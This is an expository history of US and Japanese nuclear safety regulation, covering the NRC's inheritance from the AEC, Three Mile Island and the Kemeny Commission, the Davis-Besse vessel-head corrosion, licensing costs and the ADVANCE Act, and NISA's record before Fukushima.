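Nearly all of the NRC's staff came from the AEC's regulatory division. Its first chairman, the former astronaut William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 still governed licensing, the AEC's regulations and licences remained in force, and the NRC's staff went on reviewing applications that companies had filed with the AEC, often the same ones they had been working on before the split.

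A clean start would have been hard. Nuclear engineers were still scarce, dozens of plants were under construction, and reopening every AEC decision would have halted the industry. But continuity also left the NRC with plants whose designs the AEC had already approved. One was the second reactor at Three Mile Island, on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. The AEC had issued its construction permit, and the NRC licensed it to operate in February 1978.

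### The accident

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Without that water, the generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor, and pressure in the cooling system rose. A relief valve opened to let steam out and the reactor shut down, as designed. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open.

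A light on the control panel showed that a signal to close had gone to the valve, and operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. But cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically and would have replaced the lost water, but the operators cut back the flow because their instruments showed a high water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor that they had been trained not to overfill. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and no instrument directly showed that the water around the fuel was turning to steam. About half of the core melted.

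Almost all the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), illustrated the health effects with an estimate of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the roughly two million people within 50 miles. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare independent events, the probability of exactly *k* deaths is

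*P*(*k*) = *e*^(−0.7) × 0.7^*k* / *k*!

This gives a 50 percent chance of no deaths, 35 percent of one and 12 percent of two. About 325,000 of the same people would eventually die of cancer for other reasons, so nobody could detect any extra deaths.

The commission concluded that the most serious health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, and the NRC had contributed to it. Some NRC officials wrongly believed that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might soon explode, and over the weekend the commissioners began drafting new advice on evacuation. Staff at the reactor's manufacturer and some of the NRC's own experts had the right answer, but their view took nearly three days to prevail. The accident would cost an estimated $1 billion to $2 billion. The NRC proposed to fine the operator, Metropolitan Edison, $155,000 for safety violations, the most the law allowed, according to Time's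 *Energy* article.

### The Kemeny Commission

Two weeks after the accident, President Carter appointed 12 people to investigate, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The members included a professor of nuclear engineering, the president of the steelworkers' union, the head of the National Audubon Society and a resident of Middletown, the town nearest the plant. In six months they and their staff took more than 150 formal depositions, heard sworn testimony in public and collected enough papers to fill about 300 feet of shelves. They studied only this accident and declined to judge whether the country should build more reactors.

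Other investigators had blamed the operators. Kemeny's group agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but asked why competent people had turned it down. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor also made by Babcock & Wilcox, had made much the same mistake without serious damage. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer warned that it could happen again with far worse results and asked for clear instructions to operators, but none went out. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest his superiors in the same problem, then used the agency's open-door policy to take it to two of the commissioners, whom he met a week before the accident.

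In 1979 the NRC's commissioners had no promotional mandate, but the Kemeny Commission found that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the agency's work, particularly among senior officials below the commissioners. One NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The investigators thought the NRC was so busy licensing plants that it neglected safety in those already running.

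They supported this with examples. If several plants shared a safety problem, NRC staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it. No one had yet settled what would happen if control rods failed to shut a reactor down, a dispute that had angered Stephen Hanauer at the AEC. In 1976 the ACRS asked for more study of various accidents before the second reactor at Three Mile Island began commercial operation. The staff called the issue generic and licensed the reactor two years later.

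The NRC was also slow to apply new standards to old plants. Its 1975 review plan called for containment buildings to seal in response to a wider variety of accident signals, but the agency did not check plants that already had construction permits. At Three Mile Island the building sealed only after several hours, though the delay hardly affected the amount of radiation released.

In 1975 the NRC considered requiring extra instruments to help operators understand an accident. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's trade group, objected, partly because the instruments were meant for accidents more severe than those in the design basis, and the requirement stalled. Four years later the control room at Three Mile Island could not display the full range of temperatures in the core, which added to the operators' confusion.

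Some of the other failures had little to do with promotion. The NRC and the industry had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a huge pipe, the accident at issue in the core cooling hearings, and paid much less attention to small leaks that left operators time to make mistakes. The NRC also closely reviewed only equipment it classed as "safety-related". It excluded the relief valve because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and it excluded the second valve because the relief valve was in front of it.

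The General Accounting Office's *Three Mile Island* (1980) reviewed eight investigations of the accident and found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. The operator's control over information therefore explains only part of what went wrong.

### One administrator or five commissioners

Kemeny and his colleagues recommended abolishing the NRC's five-member commission. A single administrator from outside the NRC would run a new independent agency in the executive branch, and could reorganise it and bring in new people. The president would appoint the administrator for a substantial term that did not coincide with the president's own, but could dismiss the administrator at any time. A committee of up to 15 outsiders would report on the agency's performance at least once a year.

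They had good reasons for wanting a single administrator. During the accident the commissioners had no clear procedure for decisions, and spent time on evacuation details and a press release. In normal times they had little contact with the staff who licensed plants, partly because of strict rules meant to keep them impartial in licensing disputes. But the proposal would have removed much of the protection against political override, because a president who wanted reactors quickly could have dismissed a cautious administrator and would have had only one person to replace.

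Members of Congress raised similar doubts when Kemeny appeared at a joint hearing on 31 October 1979, published in U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980). Senator Gary Hart of Colorado did not want to lose the diversity of views on a commission. Representative Jonathan Bingham of New York said he agreed with about 95 percent of the report but thought the trouble lay mainly with the staff, most of whom were "holdovers from the old AEC". Replacing five commissioners with one administrator would not by itself change the staff, but Kemeny's group hoped that the people a new administrator brought in would change it.

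Carter kept the five-member commission but gave its chairman more power. According to the NRC, his Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980 strengthened the chairman's control over administration and gave the chairman the commission's emergency powers, while all five members continued to decide policy, rules and licensing disputes. The plan dealt with the confusion of March 1979 without making the regulator's head removable at will.

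The NRC also made many practical changes. It required better operator training and clearer control rooms, and paid more attention to small leaks and human error. Before the accident it had required Three Mile Island to plan for emergencies only within two miles, but during the accident officials considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away. In 1980 the NRC extended the main planning zone to about 10 miles. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and share lessons from incidents like Davis-Besse.

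After the accident, the NRC also expanded its resident inspector programme so that at least two inspectors worked at each site. Shortly before the accident, the main NRC inspector for Three Mile Island had completed an inspection by reading the company's records and interviewing its staff, without physically examining any equipment. An inspector who works at the plant every day can check equipment such as valves directly, but he may also come to share the operators' point of view.

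### Did separation fail?

Three Mile Island can be read as evidence that the 1974 split failed. Congress had relieved the regulator of its duty to promote nuclear power, but after the 1979 accident investigators found that the same officials still held their old attitudes. The two-step licensing system also worked much as Justice Douglas had feared in 1961. The Kemeny Commission found that a full safety review came only after a company had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, which could make regulators reluctant to order big changes.

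The evidence that promotional attitudes caused the accident is weaker than this suggests. Regulators with no interest in the industry's growth could also have overlooked small leaks, and an engineer who wanted reactors to succeed had good reason to heed the warning from Davis-Besse. The case of the missing instruments comes closest to capture, since it involved deliberate industry opposition and a delay that mattered. But Carpenter and Moss's test requires a consistent pattern, and much of the other evidence looks more like poor judgement and bad management. Four years was also a short time to change an agency that had inherited its staff, rules and plants from its predecessor.

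The other reading is that separation made later correction possible. After the accident the NRC stopped issuing new operating licences until early 1980 while it worked out what to change. The AEC would have found such a pause more awkward, because slowing the industry would have conflicted with the promotional half of its mandate and embarrassed its reactor developers. Carter could also reorganise the regulator in 1980 without disturbing weapons production or energy research.

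But separation alone did not produce the corrections. In 1978 the GAO had criticised the NRC's inspections and its use of operating experience, and the Kemeny Commission found that repeated studies from inside and outside the agency had led to little improvement. Most of the changes came only after the accident at Three Mile Island. The AEC had also improved under outside pressure, after the Fermi dispute and the Calvert Cliffs ruling. Unlike the AEC's leaders, the NRC's could admit a safety problem without having to defend a reactor programme of their own, but four years after the split they had not made enough use of this advantage.

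The accident also did not show that independence was bad for nuclear power. Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House subcommittee at the October 1979 hearing, had come to accept assurances that reactors could be made safe. After the accident he leaned towards a moratorium on new construction permits until the industry and its regulators got their "houses in order". In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, a history of attempts to reform the NRC since 1979, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues argue that the agency's independence and public confidence in it have been essential to sustained nuclear growth. Udall's change of mind fits their argument, because he withdrew his support for nuclear power over the regulators' failings as well as the industry's.

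### Attempts to undo the split

Both of the AEC's successors were soon in danger. Ronald Reagan campaigned for president in 1980 on a promise to abolish DOE, and in 1982 his administration proposed moving most of its work to the Department of Commerce, but Congress did not pass the plan. The NRC had escaped Kemeny's proposal to abolish the commission, but it also faced efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. Wellock and Boyle's history ends with both agencies surviving.

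DOE therefore ended up with the AEC's weapons and reactor development work, and the NRC with its licensing and inspection. According to DOE (2025), the department still does research to keep nuclear energy available as an option for the country, while companies that want to build its designs have to convince the NRC that the designs are safe. In recent years, more than two-thirds of DOE's budget has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons, including the stockpile, research and the cleanup of contaminated sites.

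## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accused of laxity and of excess caution, 1990s to 2024

By the 1990s the NRC had worked for two decades without a promotional mandate, and critics accused it of opposite faults. Reactor owners complained that inspectors pursued trivial violations and made nuclear power too expensive. Congress's auditors at the GAO and the Union of Concerned Scientists said the agency let badly run plants decline for too long before it acted. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission Programs and Nuclear Safety Regulatory Issues* (1998), the commissioners acknowledged both complaints and said they could not be "propelled back and forth by every current in the river". Both complaints could be right, since an agency can be strict about paperwork and still miss serious damage to a reactor.

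### The budget threat of 1998

At that time NRC officials periodically graded each plant's performance, and senior managers put the worst plants on a public "Watch List". Owners thought the grades depended too much on the grader. According to *Near Death*, Wellock's slides on the episode, the consultants Towers Perrin called the grades subjective in a 1994 report. Owners also had a new reason to care because electricity markets were opening to competition, and a company that had once passed the cost of a forced shutdown on to its customers now had to take more of it out of profits.

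In June 1998 the Senate Appropriations Committee was about to consider a drastic cut to the NRC's budget. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, a strong supporter of nuclear power who chaired the subcommittee that handled the agency's money, was behind it. According to *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Jackson, 1998), the proposal would have eliminated more than 700 of 2,934 staff, including over 500 who worked on power plant oversight, nearly 40 percent of the people responsible for reactor safety. The subcommittee had compared the NRC's staff with the smaller French and Japanese programmes. Shirley Ann Jackson, the NRC's chairman, answered that France had one public utility with three standard designs, while the United States had more than 40 utilities and about 80 designs.

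By the end of July the proposed cut had shrunk to about 4 percent. The Senate had voted $470.8 million and the House $467.5 million, against a request of $488.6 million. Jackson wrote to Domenici that the Senate's bill would force the NRC to shed about 170 posts by the end of fiscal 2000 and cut back some inspections and research. The NRC reduced its staff from 2,985 to 2,896 between fiscal 1998 and 1999 (NRC 1999).

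The threat of a budget cut probably had more effect than the cut itself. In their July testimony, the commissioners broadly accepted several criticisms and agreed to move faster. Jackson had already noted that the industry had long made many of the Senate committee's complaints. Joe Colvin, who led the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, told senators that "immediate, fundamental changes in policy and culture are necessary". He also urged them to authorise the agency's budget only one year at a time, according to Newswise's *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*. The industry was using the money channel by asking legislators to keep tighter control of its regulator's budget.

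The reform that followed was better than its origins might suggest. The Nuclear Energy Institute proposed its own design for a new inspection system in July 1998. In 2000 the NRC adopted the Reactor Oversight Process, which used colour grades and quarterly figures. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) describes it as the agency's first comprehensive attempt to regulate by risk and performance. The NRC also expected more objective measures to answer the GAO's criticism, because inspectors could use them to spot a declining plant earlier. But in February 2000 the agency decided to remove about three dozen on-site inspectors, roughly a fifth of the total. Public Citizen's *NRC's Reduction in Nuclear Reactor Inspection Staff Poses Dangers* (2000) called this an abdication of responsibility.

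### Davis-Besse: from the cracks to the hole

In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made the same mistake that operators later made at Three Mile Island, but it caused no serious damage. Davis-Besse's reactor sits in a steel vessel with a bolted lid, called the vessel head, that is about 15 feet across and six inches thick. Steel sleeves called nozzles pass through the head and carry the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the reaction but corrodes carbon steel, so a thin stainless steel lining protects the inside of the head.

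The NRC's Inspector General, Hubert Bell, reported in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002) that operators at four reactors found cracked nozzles between November 2000 and April 2001. A crack running along a nozzle would ordinarily leak long before it caused a serious accident. At two of the reactors, however, some cracks ran around the nozzle. If one of those cracks went all the way around, the pressure inside the reactor could blow the control rod machinery out of the head, and cooling water would escape through the hole.

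On 3 August 2001 the NRC wrote to the owners of all 69 reactors of this general type. Twelve of the reactors already had cracks or leaks, or seemed highly likely to develop them, and the agency recommended that their owners inspect them by 31 December. Staff chose that date to give owners five months to arrange a shutdown and book scarce inspection equipment; it had no scientific basis. An owner who wanted longer had to explain why waiting would be safe.

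By the start of November the owners of ten of the twelve had inspected them or agreed to do so in time. The NRC gave an eleventh, D.C. Cook in Michigan, an extra 19 days because the plant had been idle for part of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned the twelfth, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown on 30 March 2002. It offered photographs of the vessel head from earlier shutdowns, but NRC staff found them too poor to prove anything. The company also warned of the cost of an extra shutdown, tight winter electricity supplies in north-western Ohio and higher radiation doses for the inspectors.

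The evidence against the company was strong. Davis-Besse was one of seven operating reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox, and inspectors had found cracks in all six others. On 16 November the director of the NRC's reactor office sent his superior a draft order to shut the plant by the end of the year. In the covering memorandum, he called it "unacceptable" to run any longer without an inspection. The agency's lawyers had no objection. On 21 November Travers (2001), in *Issuance of Order Regarding Response to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Bulletin 2001-01*, told the commissioners that staff intended to issue the order after at least five working days and that it would take effect immediately.

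About six days later the director had a senior manager call the president of FirstEnergy's nuclear company. The manager told him about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to persuade the NRC not to issue it. By the afternoon of 27 November the company had offered to shut the plant on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler to slow the cracking, keep its backup systems available and assign an extra operator to the control room.

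Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met the next day. An associate director asked whether to accept the offer, and three people voted to go ahead with the order instead. The associate director then asked whether a nozzle failure or another serious safety event was likely before 16 February. Everyone agreed that a nozzle failure was unlikely and that no significant safety concern ruled out running the plant until then. The three dissenters told the director that they did not feel strongly enough to file a formal objection, and he dropped the order. Nobody kept minutes or an attendance list. Staff later told the commissioners' assistants that the decision did not explicitly meet four of the five safety principles in the NRC's own guidelines, but that the plant could run safely until February. The agency did not send the company a written rationale until December 2002.

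The plant shut down on 16 February 2002. Inspectors found 24 cracks in five of its 69 nozzles. Only one crack ran around a nozzle, and it had not gone through the wall, so the damage was less severe than the staff had allowed for. But during the repairs, workers found damage that nobody at the NRC had been looking for. Beside one nozzle, corrosion had left a cavity in the steel about five inches long, four to five inches wide and six inches deep. Only the stainless steel lining, three-eighths of an inch thick, still held the cooling water in. The GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue to confront the industry since Three Mile Island.

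### The owner's costs

Bell concluded that a desire to reduce the financial impact on FirstEnergy had "driven in large part" the decision to let the plant run past December. He did not find that officials had broken a rule by considering costs. One of the NRC's performance goals was to reduce "unnecessary regulatory burden", and the director told investigators that staff should consider a company's business case if they could still maintain safety. Bell objected that the bulletin had been meant to get suspect reactors inspected promptly, and that the agency had put the secondary goal of reducing burden first.

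He also found that staff had informally raised the standard of proof. Federal rules let the NRC act when it lacks reasonable assurance that a plant is safe, but many of the staff he interviewed were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation because they worried about losing a legal challenge. The worry was needless, since the company's president had told the director that he would shut the plant if the NRC telephoned and said it was necessary.

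The commissioners rejected nearly all of this. Their chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on their behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), calling four of Bell's five findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The commissioners argued that the bulletin had always allowed owners to justify a later date. The experts had agreed unanimously that the delay raised no significant safety concern about the nozzles, they said, and the inspection proved the experts right about the cracks. They also thought it unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion, because nobody at the agency had known about it. They conceded only that staff should have documented their reasoning sooner and made sure they understood what the company was offering.

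Meserve was right about hindsight, since a cavity that size did not form in the extra weeks and a December inspection would have revealed it only about a month and a half earlier. His appeal to unanimity is less convincing, because three of the same experts had first voted to go ahead with the shutdown order. They joined the others only when the associate director asked about the danger before 16 February, and a reactor accident is nearly always unlikely in any given six weeks.

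The same difficulty had undermined the deadline. The commissioners' assistants had asked why 5 January was more dangerous than 31 December, and the staff had no good answer. If a reactor has a steady chance *f* of an accident per year, running it for 47 more days adds a risk of about

*f* × 47/365 ≈ *f*/8

No single day makes much difference, so an owner can always argue for one more. A regulator who has to prove that a particular date is a threshold will always lose that argument, however large *f* is.

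The NRC's worse failure came earlier. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the Inspector General (Bell, 2004) quoted the agency's admission of an "institutional failure" in its work at the plant during the April 2000 refuelling, when inspectors had a chance to follow up the boric acid leaks. Two resident inspectors covered the plant early the next year under the new oversight process (NRC, 2001), but it was the company that discovered the cavity in March 2002. The company had also withheld what it knew. A letter from the NRC (2004) referred to a Justice Department investigation into whether FirstEnergy's information had been complete and accurate, and in 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the agency.

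Davis-Besse meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. A company deliberately sought a decision that suited it, and the regulator shifted toward what the company wanted. But their test also requires a pattern, and the owners of ten of the other eleven suspect reactors met the December deadline. The decision is also hard to trace to the Senate's 1998 threat, although the goal of reducing burdens came out of the same decade of complaints. If the corrosion had been widespread, the NRC would have faced much heavier pressure. Robert Card, a DOE undersecretary, said that closing half the country's reactors for six months would nearly double the need for natural gas and that "it can't be done," according to Nuclear Engineering International.

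### Fees and long reviews

People who think the NRC is too cautious point first to its fees. Fees from licensees paid for roughly 90 percent of its operations in 2017, according to RadWaste Monitor. The NRC charges annual fees and also bills for work on particular applications, at a rate that had reached about $300 an hour by the early 2020s. A company with a new design therefore pays for every question the staff ask, years before it has a reactor to sell, and can't cap the bill.

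The NRC probably does not profit from slow reviews, though some critics argue that it does. Congress sets the agency's budget, and the hourly charges mainly determine which companies pay for it, so extra hours on one application do not give the agency more to spend. But an official who asks another question does not have to pay for the extra work it creates.

The reviews were long. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in March 2008 to build two more reactors and got their licence in February 2012. NuScale, an Oregon company with a design for a small reactor, applied at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, but the agency did not certify the design until January 2023. Ten months later NuScale and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first project planned with its technology, because the project's expected costs had risen and too few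 buyers had signed up for the power. Applicants can cause delay as well. In 2022 the NRC rejected an application from a start-up called Oklo, saying the company had repeatedly failed to supply information about possible accidents.

### What made reactors expensive

The more serious charge is that safety rules priced nuclear power out of the market. American reactors did become far more expensive. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, examined 107 plants and fitted their costs to the curve that economists use for technologies that become cheaper with practice:

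*C* ∝ *x*^(−*b*), learning rate = 1 − 2^(−*b*)

*C* is the cost per unit of capacity and *x* is the total capacity built so far. A learning rate of 5 percent means that costs fall by 5 percent each time total capacity doubles. For American reactors the rate was minus 115 percent, so costs more than doubled each time. The researchers also looked at the four most common standard designs separately and found no improvement there either. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest.

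They compared 61 cost categories for one widely used Westinghouse design in 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. That figure does not show what caused the increase, but a government database that the researchers consulted listed the growing number of safety rules as a cause, but also designers' reactions to those rules, rework, poor planning and low morale.

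To separate these causes they examined one structure in detail, the containment building, from 1976 to 2017. Their model treats its cost as the sum, over steel, reinforcing bars and concrete, of

volume × (price of the material + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)

This let them calculate how much each change, such as a thicker wall or slower work, had added to the cost. They then used engineering knowledge, patents and journal articles to attribute the changes to broader causes. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to "process interference, safety", meaning the effect of NRC inspectors and other safety staff on construction work. They attributed about another 30 percent to research and development, and the remaining 40 percent to a decline in workers' productivity that no rule had directly required.

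Both sides can misuse the 30 percent figure. It covers only the containment building, whose direct costs were 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. It also leaves out some effects of regulation. Part of the research and development served safety, including work on a Westinghouse design that can cool itself without operators but needs a steel shell five times as thick. Eash-Gates and colleagues also acknowledge that safety rules may have contributed indirectly to the fall in productivity. But a survey at six plants attributed 27 percent of workers' unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which had little to do with safety rules.

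Their figures are also for "overnight" cost, which excludes interest during construction. They therefore leave out the interest added by delays, one of the main ways a regulator can raise the cost of a plant. A billion dollars borrowed at 12 percent grows to $1.8 billion in five years and $3.1 billion in ten, so a rule that adds little building work but stops construction for a year can still be very expensive. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that in the worst cases during the 1970s and 1980s, changing rules forced builders to redo finished work. It also concedes that nobody knows whether the added rules were worth their cost, and that some followed accidents, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

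The evidence supports the claim that regulation was a substantial cause of higher costs, but its exact share is unknown. The evidence also does not show how much of the cost was excessive, which depends on how much the rules reduced expected losses from accidents.

### The claim that only two reactors have succeeded since 1978

About 50 reactors with construction permits issued before 1978 began operating after that year, and all of them needed an operating licence from the NRC. The last, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, had a permit from 1973 and entered service in 2016. Advocates of faster licensing often say that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. That was literally true as of 2024, when Vogtle 4 joined Vogtle 3 (2023). But the claim counts reactors by the date of their permission to build, so readers can easily suppose that the agency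 let almost no new reactors start for 45 years.

There were also few reactors for the agency to authorise. American utilities ordered none between 1978 and the late 2000s, and they eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973. Many of those orders predated both the NRC and Three Mile Island. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but after the oil embargo it grew at less than half that rate, leaving utilities with far more capacity on order than they needed. Interest rates then rose sharply. In 1983 a group of public utilities in Washington State defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two reactors they had abandoned.

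The regulator contributed to this, but its effect is hard to isolate. The new requirements after Three Mile Island lengthened construction just as borrowing became most expensive. A utility deciding whether to order a reactor in 1985 would have considered both this added expense and the fact that it didn't need the electricity.

The years after 2000 are a better test because companies did apply for licenses. The Energy Innovation Reform Project recounts that Congress raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to handle an expected wave of applications, most of which never came. The agency still licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018. Companies never started serious construction on ten of them, mostly because natural gas had become cheap. They abandoned two more, at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, in 2017 after spending $9 billion. The remaining two, at Vogtle, took about four years to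 license and more than eleven to build. Finland and France, which have their own regulators, had similar delays and overruns on new reactors. The claim about two reactors is therefore poor evidence that the NRC refused plants worth having, although these figures don't account for companies that never applied because they expected a slow and costly review.

### Congress changes the instructions

Congress had lost patience by then. In January 2019 President Trump signed the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, which dealt mainly with money and deadlines and did not change the agency's purpose. It limited the annual fees on operating reactors, made the NRC set schedules for its reviews and report long delays, and gave the agency until the end of 2027 to write licensing rules suited to reactors of any type. The existing rules had developed around reactors cooled by ordinary water.

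The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 after the Senate passed it 88 to 2, went further. Congress cut the hourly rate the NRC charges companies developing advanced reactors and, according to the NRC, gave the agency new tools to strengthen its workforce. Section 501 required the commissioners to rewrite their mission statement within a year to include regulating in a manner that "is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the use and deployment of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

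Supporters could defend the new mission as a correction for officials who are too cautious because they expect blame only for accidents. Section 501 also requires the mission to remain consistent with the older Acts, including the standard of adequate protection. On this reading, the word "unnecessarily" is important because it leaves in place any restriction needed for safety.

Opponents could reply that Congress had brought back part of the dual mandate. The new wording resembles the AEC's old aim of avoiding "excessive requirements", and the meaning of "unnecessarily" depends on who judges the risk and what they want. At Davis-Besse, a goal of reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" helped persuade officials to set aside a shutdown order, even though the goal officially ranked below safety.

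As written, the section does not create a dual mandate. The AEC had to encourage an industry, whereas the NRC only has to avoid obstructing one without good reason, and it can comply even in a year when nobody orders a reactor. The mission statement that the commissioners adopted in January 2025 leans further towards promotion, describing the agency as protecting the public by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. Four months later, the White House cited the ADVANCE Act when it ordered the NRC to move much faster.

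## Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Congress separated nuclear safety from promotion in 1974, but Japan kept them in one ministry until 2012. Its main regulator from 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. There is strong evidence that the industry had helped shape the rules it was supposed to follow. It is less certain whether a stricter regulator would have prevented the accident, and Japan's judges have disagreed about this.

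### A safety agency inside the promoting ministry

In 1973 oil supplied about three-quarters of Japan's energy, and Japan imported nearly all of its oil. After the oil crises of that decade, the government turned to nuclear power for energy security. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the National Diet of Japan's inquiry into the accident, wrote in its report, *The official report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), that nuclear power became "an unstoppable force, immune to scrutiny by civil society". By 2010 the country had 54 reactors, and that June METI's energy plan called for at least 14 more by 2030.

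The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was responsible for safety, but the ministry above it, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), had a dual mandate. METI's minister licensed reactors and also had to make sure that the country had enough electricity. NISA was a special body within METI's Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the office responsible for energy supply. *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, by the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, describes NISA's place within the agency.

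A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), had five expert members and reported to the Cabinet Office. It wrote safety guidelines and double-checked NISA's licence reviews, but it could only advise. It was short of staff and relied on part-time advisers for technical questions when it revised its guidelines. *Lessons From Fukushima* (2013), a comparison of four inquiries into the accident, recounts a private panel's finding that nobody had clearly divided the work between NISA and the NSC, so each could assume that the other had checked something.

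METI's officials usually changed posts every two or three years, and the same person could promote nuclear power, regulate it and then go back to promoting it. Someone who expected to return to the energy side had a reason not to make enemies there. Rotation also made officials less competent, which may have mattered more. The private panel pointed out that the ministries preferred generalists, while the utilities had far more money and technical knowledge. An inspector who arrived without training in reactors and left after two years depended heavily on the company's explanations.

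Some officials later took jobs in the industry, a practice known in Japan as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had become executives or advisers at power companies over 50 years. Toru Ishida, who had run the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy until the summer of 2010, joined TEPCO as an adviser the following January. Science 2.0's *Fukushima report questions US nuclear safety culture* lists this revolving door among the features that made NISA look like a captured agency. Sixty-eight is not many over that period, though, and a job offer does not prove that the official did anything to earn it. The practice could still have influenced the much larger number of officials who hoped for such an offer.

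The utilities negotiated with regulators through a lobbying association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. Both sides had told the public for decades that Japanese reactors were safe, and both worried about lawsuits from opponents. When residents challenged reactor licences in court, the government argued that its existing rules were good enough. The Investigation Committee thought officials hesitated to regulate severe accidents because a new requirement would imply that the old rules had been inadequate. Even an honest official who didn't want a job at TEPCO could have reasoned this way.

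### The falsified inspection records

In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, wrote to the ministry about an inspection in 1989. His team had found cracks in a steam dryer, a component that removes water droplets from the reactor's steam, and TEPCO had asked the team to edit the cracks out of a video. Officials asked TEPCO to do its own investigation of the allegation and gave the company Sugaoka's name.

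NISA took over the case when the agency opened in January 2001, but did not make the falsification public until 29 August 2002. It suspected 29 instances at three plants, some dating from the 1980s. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

Naming Sugaoka to TEPCO did lasting harm because it showed any other employee or contractor who knew of a false record that the regulator might name them too if they reported it. Officials may have needed to describe the inspection to TEPCO to investigate it, but they did not need to identify the man who had reported it.

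TEPCO's engineers had a partial excuse for hiding cracks in its reactors. Japanese rules had no standard for which cracks were safe to leave in an ageing reactor, and in effect required old parts to meet the standard for new ones. The engineers believed the cracks were harmless, but they hid them instead of asking for a better rule, which Japan adopted in 2003. The ministry was not always lenient. In November 2002 it ordered the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi to stay shut for a year because TEPCO had cheated on a test of the containment.

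The scandal also led NISA to make periodic safety reviews a legal requirement from October 2003. But according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, by the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, NISA stopped collecting operators' estimates of accident probabilities and their plans for severe accidents as part of those reviews. It also stopped evaluating the review reports itself. As a result, it learned less from the reviews about the most serious accidents.

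### The tsunami estimates

The first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and their seawater cooling pumps stood at 4 metres. TEPCO's designers in the 1960s had planned for a tsunami of about 3 metres. In February 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new method for estimating tsunami heights, and TEPCO used it to raise the figure to 5.7 metres. The National Diet of Japan's commission later found that power companies had been improperly involved in drawing up the method and that the regulator, NISA, had accepted it without checking whether it was valid.

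In July 2002 the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion published an assessment that pointed to a much larger danger. A "tsunami earthquake", which raises far bigger waves than its shaking would suggest, could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where no record of one existed. The assessment put the chance at about 20 percent in 30 years for the whole zone, and about 6 percent for any particular part of it. If *f* is the yearly chance in one part,

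1 − (1 − *f*)^30 = 0.06, so *f* ≈ 0.002

or about once in 500 years. Using a later analysis by the civil engineers, TEPCO put the chance of a wave above its design height at around one in 10,000 per year. Some of the difference was legitimate, since the engineers gave weight to experts who doubted that such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima, and not every earthquake would send a wave that high to the plant.

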